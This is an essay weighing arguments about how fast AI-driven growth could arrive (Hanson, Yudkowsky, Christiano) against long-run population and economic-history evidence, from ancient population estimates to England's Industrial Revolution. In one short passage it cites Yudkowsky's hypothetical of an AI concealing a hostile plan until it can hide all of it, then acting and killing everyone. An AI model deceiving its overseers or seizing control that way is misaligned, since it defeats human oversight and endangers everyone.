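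Hanson pointed out that self-improving technology is not new. People use one kind of tool to improve another, and the chain of improvements often leads back to the first tool. When such a loop is short and its links are strong, all the tools in it can improve together very quickly. But these bursts usually run out, and by his count no more than three in history have substantially changed world economic growth.

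Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to show what Yudkowsky's scenario would require. The company picks a set of tools that are good at improving one another, spends millions improving them over many rounds, and keeps the results to itself. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

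The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart had chosen the most powerful invention of the century and foreseen in detail how people would use it. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

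Hanson doubts that a glimpse of today's software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A self-improving loop therefore tends to stay small if it is isolated from the rest of the economy, while others can copy its results if it is connected. Hanson thinks this is why early farmers and industrialists did not leave everyone else as far behind as the first successful form of life did.

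Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The reply is partly persuasive, because Engelbart's tools could help programmers but not replace them, so every round of improvement still depended on ordinary human minds. An AI that did the programming itself would remove that limit, and a million copies of it could perhaps supply the thousands of small insights too. The copies would still depend on people for chips, electricity and most of what they knew about the physical world. Hanson did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams do.

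### A worse version comes first

Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He agrees that AI will help build better AI and that this will lead to runaway growth. But he argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy.

The argument against a sudden jump relies on competition. If investors would pay a certain sum for an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth paying half as much six months earlier for one that could merely transform it, because the earlier investors would have had six months of enormous profits. A jump straight from useless to all-powerful AI would therefore mean that many well-funded companies had missed an obvious opportunity.

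Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that before an AI is great at improving AI, it will be mediocre at it. In the 2021 discussion he added that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If the technology takes a year to double in usefulness when people are doing the research, AI would take over that research with a doubling time of about a year rather than ten seconds. Once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. This pattern matches the growth equation with B = 1, so Christiano's path also ends in an explosion, but people would see it coming.

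He also answers the argument about chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales team. When it hires one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy gains early.

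Yudkowsky accepts that this should make AI's path look somewhat different from evolution's, but not that it makes the path smooth. Human evolution still shows that a small change can bring a very wide range of abilities, and companies looking for such a change might find it all at once.

### How fast is gradual?

Christiano offered a test to separate the two views. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise, any one-year doubling would pass the test, because a four-year period containing it would also show a doubling.

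This is extremely fast by ordinary standards, although people usually call it a "slow takeoff". Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, more than five times the recent rate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes Christiano's gradual path as much faster than any mainstream view predicts. A government used to growth of 3% would have only a few years to adapt.

To fail the test, growth would have to speed up much more sharply than it would if the old acceleration resumed. In the growth equation, each doubling of output divides the doubling time by 2^B. With B = 2, a one-year doubling immediately follows a four-year doubling, so hyperbolic growth passes the test whenever B is 2 or less. Historical estimates of B for world output lie between about 0.5 and 1. With Roodman's value of 0.55, the first one-year doubling would start about nine and a half years after the start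 of a four-year doubling.

There are few historical parallels, even on a longer timescale. Kokotajlo looked for cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 come close, since output doubled then but not in the previous 1,200 years. But they don't quite count, because output had already doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

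*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that world output could also fail Christiano's test when AI improves gradually. Suppose AI produces 1% of output and doubles every three months, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total output rises by 18% in the first year and more than triples in the second, with no four-year doubling beforehand. Output passes the test only if AI has large economic effects while it is still improving relatively slowly.

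Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one-third. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of a four-year doubling coming first fell about four points after his debate with Yudkowsky, to 69%.

### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that smooth progress in technology need not have smooth effects. An AI may share 95% of its design with a later system but have far less than 95% of its ability. He cites AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which used mostly familiar methods but played Go far better than earlier programs. Even a steady rise in ability can have sudden consequences. An AI that could conceal only 95% of a hostile plan might do nothing for fear of discovery, but would act once it could conceal all of it.

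He also expects regulation to keep the effects of early AI out of the economic figures. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years, and an AI that could drive safely would still need permission to use the roads. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, there is no warning in world output, which keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

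The table summarises what Yudkowsky and Christiano said about possible evidence. Codex was an early AI coding assistant from OpenAI.

| Evidence | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Income from Codex | Below $10 million a year at first, then doubling about once a year | Could stagnate for five years or leap ahead within two |
| Investment in AI | Probably trillions of dollars before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Might reach trillions, but the decisive system could be an odd prototype outside the main field |
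| A product that goes from useless to hugely valuable | Rare where many companies are already investing | Common in the history of technology, though regulation may limit its earnings |
| World growth of 10% a year because of AI | Expected on the way to faster growth | Possible, but would look like Christiano's forecast coming true |

Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research reached $1 trillion in a single year after totalling only $100 billion in all previous years, because competitors would have had no time to fill the gaps. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then abruptly change their minds.

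Yudkowsky found it harder to name anything that would support his view before the end. Christiano objected that surprising events can't count in favor of a theory that made no distinctive predictions. The objection is fair. It doesn't make a sudden break less likely, but it means that neither steady progress nor an occasional surprise is strong evidence for or against one.

They eventually found one bet, which Christiano announced in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Systems from both Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. The result is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view because he had thought it more likely. But the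 bet was about how soon AI would reach one level of ability, and fast progress towards that level is compatible with either account of what happens next.

Part of the disagreement is about what should be smooth. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A few specialists notice when it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200. IQ grows at a steady rate, but the change that matters to most people is sudden. Christiano replies that he is willing to predict gradual change in practical measures too, such as the work AI does or what people pay for it. That makes his view easier to test, and Alexander thinks it leaves Yudkowsky with more to prove, because after a long period of gradual change we need positive evidence to believe that a huge, sudden one is coming.

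### Are the growth assumptions justified?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the evidence for an intelligence explosion is too weak for so large a claim. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but questions whether their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, compared with less than 18 months in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

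Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find, for AI as well as for people. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Energy, materials and the laws of physics set further limits. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

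Thorstad finds little in the philosophical literature to outweigh these points. David Chalmers, for example, argues that more intelligent designers will make proportionately more intelligent machines, and cites the difference between what Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

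That is a strong objection to Bostrom's timetable and to the word "unquestionably" in Good's passage, but a weaker one to the possibility of a sudden break in economic growth. Falling returns would slow a fixed number of researchers, but a self-improving AI also adds to the research effort. In Thorstad's example of computer chips, each doubling of transistor numbers took only about 15% more effort than the one before. If every doubling of AI's ability doubled the effective research effort, and AI were as easy to improve as chips, progress would speed up. If AI were as hard to improve as the American economy as a whole, where each doubling takes about eight times the effort of the one before, progress would slow down.

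Even if bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its present speed, it would still fit a decade of progress at today's rate into a year. The linear gains in chess ratings are partly a result of the scale used, since each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. Thorstad accepts that falling returns may not seriously hinder progress a short way beyond present knowledge, which could be enough to transform an economy.

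In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson finds that steep but continuous progress could take AI from being readily able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do all of them in less than a year. He measures what AI could do, not what companies use it for. Regulation, slow adoption and physical bottlenecks would affect AI's economic impact much more than its abilities, so AI could improve rapidly while output took years to catch up.

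## Whether ancient figures can tell smooth acceleration from jumps

If economic growth accelerated smoothly, it should have been speeding up for thousands of years before the first factory, whereas if farming was a distinct growth mode, the growth rate should have stayed roughly constant until shortly before industry took over. A reliable record of world population from 10,000 BCE to 1500 would do much to settle which is right, because incomes changed so little that population is a fair guide to output. No such record exists, and most of the figures economists use instead trace back to one popular reference book.

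### One atlas behind most of the series

The book is the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). Colin McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer took nearly all his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from the atlas, and used estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey for earlier dates. Charles Jones copied Kremer's figures into his own 1999 paper.

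What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) names only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run, by Brad De Long and Angus Maddison. Both depend on the atlas. De Long's does so through Kremer's population figures, which he used as a starting point. Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps in his figures for years after 1500 and relied on it far more heavily for earlier years. According to Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), he changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000. HYDE, a Dutch database of environmental history, also draws on the atlas.

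| Series | Population before 1500 | Income before 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones from 10,000 BCE | None |
| De Long | Kremer | Calculated from population growth |
| Maddison | Mostly McEvedy and Jones | His own estimates |
| HYDE | McEvedy and Jones among its sources | None |

De Long notes in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) that nearly all published population estimates are close together, though one for about 5000 BCE is eight times as high as the others. He adds that this does not mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". Some of the agreement is deliberate, because McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones.

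De Long's income figures add little independent evidence. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, so he used that relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. In his series without the adjustment for new goods, income per person falls from $459 in 1100 to $331 in 1300. The fall reflects slower population growth in Kremer's table, not evidence about medieval living standards.

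### How the atlas arrived at its numbers

McEvedy and Jones based their figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE on the population density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. They assumed a tenth of that density for early humans, who ate more meat, because an area of land supports far fewer meat-eaters than plant-eaters. They guessed that a quarter of the range of *Homo erectus* was habitable, which gave 1.7 million people. They raised this to 4 million because humans later spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, roughly doubling their territory, and because the climate improved. The assumed density is similar to that of Aboriginal Australians, but the total also depends on the guess about habitable land.

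*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph. One paragraph near the end of McEvedy and Jones's atlas closely matches Kremer's table. They write there that population grew by nearly 50% in the fifth millennium BCE, doubled in each of the next three millennia, and doubled again in the following 500 years. Kremer's figures for 5000, 4000, 3000, 2000, 1000 and 500 BCE are 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million.

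McEvedy and Jones described cycles of population growth rather than a smooth acceleration. In their account, growth sped up until about 500 BCE, slowed, and stopped after the year 200. A medieval cycle of growth and decline followed, and then a modern one. Kremer's table shows the same pattern. Growth reached 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BCE and did not exceed that rate until after the year 1000, when the population was more than twice as large.

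Their estimate for the year 1 is especially problematic. They chose a low figure because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted, so a researcher who finds exponential growth in these numbers may just be recovering that assumption.

Guinnane found similar guesswork in the figures for individual countries. In 63% of countries, the population change between the years 1 and 1000 is a multiple of 50%, and in about a third the population exactly doubles. The atlas has figures for Burma from 400 BCE, although the evidence it cites begins with a count of houses in 1783. It puts Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's at every date before 1900, because McEvedy and Jones had no better basis for an estimate than a comparison with Iran.

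Even the figures for well-documented countries have large errors. In the atlas, the population of England and Wales grows by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but historians who reconstructed the population from births and deaths found that it fell slightly.

McEvedy and Jones described their typical answer as "fairly certain within an order of magnitude". They usually left out words like "perhaps" because too many of them make tedious reading, and said they had not often "just pulled figures out of the sky".

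### Why the year 1 matters so much

Some comparisons are still useful despite errors this large. Even a large error in the starting or ending population has little effect on average annual growth over ten thousand years. Doubling the estimate for 10,000 BCE, from 4 million to 8 million, lowers average growth up to the year 1 from 0.037% to 0.031% a year.

The figure for the year 1 has much more influence, because it ends one period and starts the next. If it is too low, growth looks too slow before that date and too fast afterwards. The next table keeps Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1500 (425 million) and changes only the figure for the year 1.

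| Population in year 1 | Growth a year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth a year, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.032% | 0.096% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 230 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

If world population in the year 1 was about a third higher than Kremer's estimate, the acceleration disappears, and if it was 300 million, growth slowed instead. With the 75% margin that Roodman uses for that year, the true figure could be as high as about 300 million.

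Paul Christiano, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, explains why he had thought growth must have accelerated. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years:

5^(10,000 / 1,700) ≈ 13,000

If the population had grown at the later rate before the year 1, when it was 170 million, only about 13,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BCE. The estimate for that date is 4 million, which is uncertain but surely not 300 times too high, so earlier growth must have been slower.

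The argument is much weaker if growth after the year 1 was slower than that. If population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 2^(10,000/1,500), or about 100-fold growth, and a plausible starting population of about 2 million. Christiano accepted that an error of 50% in the figure for the year 1 could produce this result, and he provisionally agreed that the data cannot establish whether growth sped up over the long period before the Industrial Revolution.

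### A test that stops in 1700

Garfinkel estimated the feedback exponent, B, from the population figures up to 1700. The 95% range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, and zero, which means exponential growth, is well inside it. When he started in 10,000 BCE and added later figures one at a time, his estimate of B did not become clearly greater than zero until about 1750.

The result depends on how much weight each period gets. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, B was clearly above zero for most of the series, but mainly because of one data point, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until about the Industrial Revolution. That period includes the beginning of farming, so the higher estimate could reflect a single transition as easily as continuous acceleration.

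He stopped at 1700 because including later data would produce a positive B on either view. Suppose population did not grow before 1700 and then grew by exactly 2% a year. That would be one jump with no feedback, but a regression on the whole series would still give a positive B, because the growth rate was higher when the population was larger. So Kremer's estimate of about 1 for the whole series cannot rule out a one-off transition.

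Bad data could also have pushed Garfinkel's estimate down. If a population figure is too high, growth in the following period looks too slow, so the regression pairs a large population with slow growth. Random errors like this make B look smaller than it is. McEvedy and Jones's preference for an exponential curve would also push the estimate of B towards zero. Garfinkel gives the regression little weight because he regards many of the figures as close to armchair guesses.

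### B equal to 1, or merely above 0

Roodman objects that evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against B > 0, which matters a great deal when the data are this weak. Kremer's population estimates rise about 106-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Over that period, the growth rate should rise by the same factor if B is 1, about tenfold if B is 0.5, and only about threefold if B is 0.25. A threefold rise over 11,500 years would be very hard to detect in figures that could be wrong by half or more.

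Garfinkel's range for B rules out 1 but includes 0.25, so it is good evidence against Kremer's simple model in the farming era, as far as the figures can be trusted, but it does not show that growth was exponential. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. He had begun by testing B = 1, and when he realised that B > 0 was the more important question, he only partly rewrote the essay.

The size of B still matters when it is above zero. At the recent growth rate of 3.5% a year, a B of 0.2 would put the singularity 143 years away, compared with 52 years for Roodman's 0.55. A much smaller change would also be enough to cancel a weak feedback.

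### Simplicity and noise

If we can't use the ancient figures to choose between the two histories, the choice depends on which was more plausible to begin with. Christiano favours continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation, partly because it is simpler. A model with three exponential modes needs a growth rate for each mode and a date for each transition, and we don't know any of these numbers in advance. If one extra number could equally well take any of ten values, each version of the model starts with only a tenth of the model's probability, and the best version has to fit the data closely enough to make up for that.

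Christiano also thinks Garfinkel uses traditional history inconsistently. People take the three-mode model seriously largely because they share the belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions, and he thinks that belief rests on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures Garfinkel rejects. After 1500, where the data are better, growth rose over several centuries, and he says three exponentials fit this very badly. Discarding the figures between the years 1 and 1500 also removes some evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbolic curve would predict.

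Garfinkel replies that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ in kind. Farming societies got almost all their energy from plants and muscles, moved goods no faster than wind or animals allowed, and did very little organised research. He would be surprised if one equation with fixed parameters described growth through all these changes. He also doubts the evidence from 1500 to 1800. Most of the figures are still rough estimates, and the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes gave population a boost that may never recur.

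Christiano accepts that the move from foraging to farming could have been a real break, because farmers can increase their food supply in a way that foragers cannot. But he thinks the industrial transition is less likely to have been sudden, because it involved many different changes. If energy, transport, education and research all affected growth and each changed at a different time, total growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel answers that they did all change within the same few centuries, and that historians think some of the changes caused others, although he finds their explanations incomplete.

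Christiano has the better argument about the list, because a list of differences can't establish that they arrived together. Garfinkel is more persuasive about simplicity, since a simple equation gains little from being simple if we already know that it leaves out large changes in how economies worked. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is similarly cautious, calling the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

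The disagreement has a limited effect on forecasts. Christiano concludes from the historical record only that growth may or may not accelerate soon, and he would still think so if he changed his mind about the farming era. A theory in which revolutions occur for unknown reasons gives no grounds for ruling out another revolution.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population without the atlas. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in a piece of charcoal or bone indicates its age. More people leave more hearths and graves, so if a region has twice as many dated remains from one century as from the century before, its population may have doubled.

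The counts need correcting because older remains have had longer to decay or wash away. For example, if 10% of the surviving deposits disappeared every thousand years, a constant population would seem to grow by about 0.01% a year. That is more than a quarter of the average growth in Kremer's table before the year 1. A constant rate of loss would add the same amount to apparent growth at every date, so it could not by itself make steady growth look like acceleration.

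Garfinkel looked at published population curves based on such counts for several regions, including China. Most show a large burst of growth over a fairly short period, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then levels off or falls. Over the few thousand years around each burst, population grew on average about as fast as the usual estimates of world population growth between the years 1 and 1500.

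If these curves are right, growth was already that fast when the world had far fewer people, which counts against B = 1. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets each region's fastest period against the world average. The bursts also happened at different times in different places. Many sudden regional increases could add up to a fairly smooth rise in world population, so the curves are better evidence for local jumps than for a global one.

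Christiano doubts that radiocarbon counts can track changes in growth when people are also changing how they live. This problem is serious for the beginning of farming, because a permanent village may leave far more datable rubbish per person than a moving camp, so settling down could look like a population boom. He also notes that many of these regions had farming well before the burst. If archaeologists decide when farming became "intensive" by looking for the point where population takes off, the explanation is circular.

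Garfinkel didn't know whether they had done so. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question. He had also relied on published graphs, and pointed readers to a more rigorous analysis that Alex Lintz was then carrying out.

Genetic data turned out to be even less useful. Geneticists estimate "effective population size", which depends on genetic diversity and can move in the opposite direction from the number of people. If a group of farmers wiped out and replaced its neighbours, total population could rise while diversity fell. Garfinkel had hoped that effective and actual population size would grow at similar rates, but agreed that they probably don't after another commenter explained the problem.

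### A hyperbola only from 1700

A more recent analysis of population figures combines a weak early acceleration with a later break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used HYDE for the years before 1800 and modern sources for later dates. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found that population grew almost exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years. After that it slowly sped up. One equation covers the whole period up to 1700:

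growth rate = 0.036% × (1 + population / 390 million)

When the population is small, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At 390 million people, the growth rate is twice as high as it is for a small population. For much larger populations, it becomes nearly proportional to population, as in von Foerster's curve. The equation reaches a singularity only in the year 3130.

Around 1693, the figures leave this path. Yakovenko fits the next three centuries with an equation of the same form but different numbers:

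growth rate = 0.169% × (1 + population / 443 million)

The two curves meet at a population of 580 million, where the first gives growth of 0.09% a year and the second 0.39%, so growth rises about fourfold at the switch. If the earlier pattern had continued, the world would have about 800 million people today, a tenth of the actual number. The second curve has its singularity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date, but Yakovenko stresses that it applies only after 1700.

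His early curve is consistent with Garfinkel's regression. Between 10,000 BCE and 1693, its growth rate rises about 2.5-fold while population rises 129-fold, which corresponds to an average B of about 0.2. On this account, the farming era had some positive feedback, but far too little to produce modern growth by itself.

The fit is weaker evidence for a sudden break than it looks. Yakovenko gives no margins of error for the ancient figures, and HYDE partly depends on McEvedy and Jones. Fitting two curves instead of one also gives him more numbers to adjust. He attributes the switch to industry and fossil fuels, but Garfinkel points out that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century.

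Yakovenko's forecast shows that a close fit doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. He modified the second curve so that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The actual population has already passed 8.23 billion and is still growing.

Other researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from similar figures. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that von Foerster's curve works best for the first 290 years of the industrial period. But *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits hyperbolas to population and output over the past two thousand years and concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth. It places the major change in population growth between 425 BCE and 510 CE, a period for which the evidence is much poorer.

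## Whether the Industrial Revolution broke the trend

The Industrial Revolution is a much better test than the farming era, because England has wage records and reasonable population estimates going back to the thirteenth century. They suggest that England's growth changed in more than one step, over about two and a half centuries.

### When growth began in England

Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and later plagues halved England's population. Each surviving worker had more land, so real wages rose a great deal. When the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both population and wages were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

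Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, infer that productivity had not grown in the meantime. If people had found better methods, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300. The simplest version of their model is

wage = constant × productivity / population^α

The exponent α measures how strongly extra people push wages down when land is fixed. The three economists estimated it from the Black Death, which changed the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. With α, they could calculate productivity in each decade from wages and population.

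The table shows their estimates of productivity growth per decade, with 95% ranges in brackets. They prefer the middle column.

| Period | If land matters less after 1760 | If land matters as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 0% (−1 to 1) | 0% (−1 to 1) |
| 1600–1800 | 2% (1 to 4) | 3% (1 to 5) |
| From 1810 | 5% (3 to 8) | 16% (11 to 20) |

The columns differ after 1810 because of coal. England's population grew very rapidly after 1760, yet wages rose. If land had still mattered as much as before, only enormous productivity gains could explain this. But steam engines let people get energy from coal instead of from fields and forests. In the preferred version, 10% more land would have raised output by about 5% before 1760 but by only 3% in 1860. Population growth therefore held wages down less, so smaller productivity gains can explain their rise. This reduced dependence on land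 raised output, and whether productivity growth jumped around 1810 depends largely on whether we count it as a productivity gain.

These estimates can't show whether growth rose in steps or gradually, because the model allows only two changes of pace and fixes one in 1810. In the preferred version, the ranges for the last two periods also overlap. The date of 1600 is better supported, since the model could have put the first change anywhere between 1550 and 1800. Philippon found breaks in British income per person at similar dates, around 1650 and 1830.

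Earlier research had already made the revolution look more gradual. In the 1980s the economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. If income grew more slowly to reach the same level, it must have started higher. For example, if income stood at 100 in 1830 after growing by 1% a year since 1760, it was 50 in 1760. If it grew by only 0.5% a year, it was already 70 in 1760. As Bouscasse and colleagues explain, the revision implies that substantial growth came earlier.

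In 2015, Stephen Broadberry's team published estimates of British output per person that rise slowly but steadily from 1270. This is hard to reconcile with zero productivity growth before 1600. Longer working years don't obviously explain the rise, because by one estimate the English worked about as many days a year in the early seventeenth century as before the Black Death. If Broadberry's team is right, growth sped up around 1600 but did not begin then. The very slow growth implied by Kremer's population figures is also possible, since it falls within the range that Bouscasse and colleagues give for the period before 1600.

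### From farms to factories

The figures that look most like a sudden break are for output per hour. British output per hour rose by only 2% between 1700 and 1780, then by 44% in the next forty years. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain the change with a model in which people can make the same good in two ways:

farm output = farm productivity × capital^0.1 × labour^0.6 × land^0.3

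factory output = factory productivity × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

Farms have diminishing returns because land is fixed, whereas doubling the capital and labour in factories doubles their output. Firms build factories only when factory productivity is high enough to cover the cost of hiring capital and labour away from farms.

In a Malthusian economy, that cost stays constant in the long run, because population growth brings wages back down. So if factory methods improve at all, they must eventually become profitable. Suppose a factory needs £1.50 of labour and capital to make £1 of goods. If its methods improve by 1.2% a year, the cost falls below £1 after about 34 years. At 0.1% a year, it still does so after about 400 years. Hansen and Prescott therefore call the transition "inevitable".

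In their simulation, the share of labour and capital used on farms falls below 1% within three generations of 35 years each, although underlying productivity growth does not accelerate. Factory productivity grows by about 1.2% a year throughout, including the centuries before anyone builds a factory, much as Hanson's industrial mode grows unseen before it dominates.

That is also the model's weakest point, because it is unclear who would be improving factory technology before any factories exist. Population size doesn't affect the pace of improvement, so the transition comes with time, however large the population is. Bad policy can delay it by holding factory productivity down. Hansen and Prescott suggest this could explain why England industrialised before China, even though China may have had more useful knowledge.

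Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) ran the model on English data from 1245 to 1845 in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*. In their results, factories first appear in 1745, when they use 31% of capital and 12% of labour. They use more than 95% of capital by 1870 and more than 95% of labour by 1895, so even this switch takes well over a century.

The three economists conclude that the transition could not realistically have come much earlier, but their results give little support for this. They set factory productivity at the level that makes factories profitable in 1745, and nobody can observe what it was before then. They argue that farm productivity peaked in the fifteenth century and then stagnated, which gave factories time to catch up. Yet when they removed the decline after the peak from the simulation, factories still appeared in 1745, because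 population growth brought wages back down. The decline is also doubtful, because Bouscasse and colleagues trace a drop of over a fifth between 1540 and 1550 to an error in the productivity series that Hansen and colleagues used.

### Parents and schooling

Hansen and Prescott take technological progress as given, while Galor and Weil (1997) try to explain it in *Population, Technology, and Growth*. In their model, technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated. Parents decide how many children to have and how much schooling to give them.

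Schooling is worth little when technology hardly changes, because children can learn to farm by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, the parents' experience goes out of date, and children who can work out how to use new ones have an advantage. Parents therefore pay for schooling only if technology improves faster than a certain rate.

To see how this produces a sudden change, suppose that every 100 million unschooled people improve technology by 0.1% a year, and that the threshold for schooling is 0.5%. As population grows from 100 million to 500 million, progress rises from 0.1% to 0.5% a year. Population growth absorbs the gains, so income per person stays the same. Just above 500 million, some parents start to educate their children. Educated workers might raise progress to 0.7%, which makes schooling worth more, so parents choose more of it. Each continues to raise the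 other until progress settles at, say, 2%.

In Galor and Weil's model, the economy has a stable state without schooling, and it returns there after a plague or a good harvest. Once the population reaches a threshold, that state disappears and growth takes off. Roodman wanted an equation that would produce growth in episodes, and this model produces one episode. Its timing depends on the state of the economy rather than on a date written into the formula.

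In this model, scale makes the transition inevitable, but luck can affect its timing. For a range of populations below the critical size, the economy has a second stable state, with schooling and fast growth. A large enough shock could move it there early, though Galor and Weil don't explore this.

The timing fits England only partly. People born there between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 9.1 for those born around 1900. Mass schooling came much too late to have started growth in 1600. It better explains why growth continued in the late nineteenth century, and why that growth raised incomes instead of mainly raising population. As progress speeds up in the model, parents at first have more children because they can afford to, and later have fewer because they spend more on educating each one.

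A theory based on population also has to explain why the revolution began in Britain. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel points out that China was similarly advanced and had roughly thirty times as many people. Galor and Weil accept that culture and policy could change when a country took off. Christiano thinks Europe was technologically exceptional by 1700, but another commenter replies that many historians see little difference between Europe and China then.

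### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen gives more weight to conditions peculiar to England. In Garfinkel's summary of his account, expanding trade created a boom, especially in textiles, which made English wages unusually high and gave employers a strong reason to replace workers with machines. Energy was also unusually cheap, because England had large, accessible coal reserves and people already burned coal in place of wood. Work in trade and manufacturing encouraged more people to learn to read and calculate. Together these conditions made it worth developing steam power and, later, organised research, which kept growth going after the gains from trade would have run out.

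The same machine might save money in one country and lose it in another. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an engine does the work of two people. In England each worker costs £20 a year and the engine burns £15 of coal, so it saves £25. Elsewhere each worker costs £8 and the coal costs £30, so the engine loses £14. English engineers therefore build engines and gradually improve them. Once the engines need only a third as much coal, they save £6 a year even in the second country. A change that starts because prices happen to favour it in one country can then spread to others.

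Allen describes a tipping point, as Galor and Weil do, but in his account population size alone would not have been enough to reach it. Hansen and Prescott's model, in which labour has the same share of income on farms and in factories, also lacks the labour-saving motive. If Allen is right, an England without coal might have had a trade boom that faded.

The table gives energy use in England and Wales in petajoules. The figures, which Bouscasse and colleagues take from the historian Tony Wrigley, show how much coal mattered.

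| Year | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, though Garfinkel's point that it mattered little before the nineteenth century may be true of steam power. The table also shows no sudden start. Total energy use grew by about 0.7% a year from 1560 to 1700, 1.6% in the second half of the eighteenth century and 2.5% in the first half of the nineteenth.

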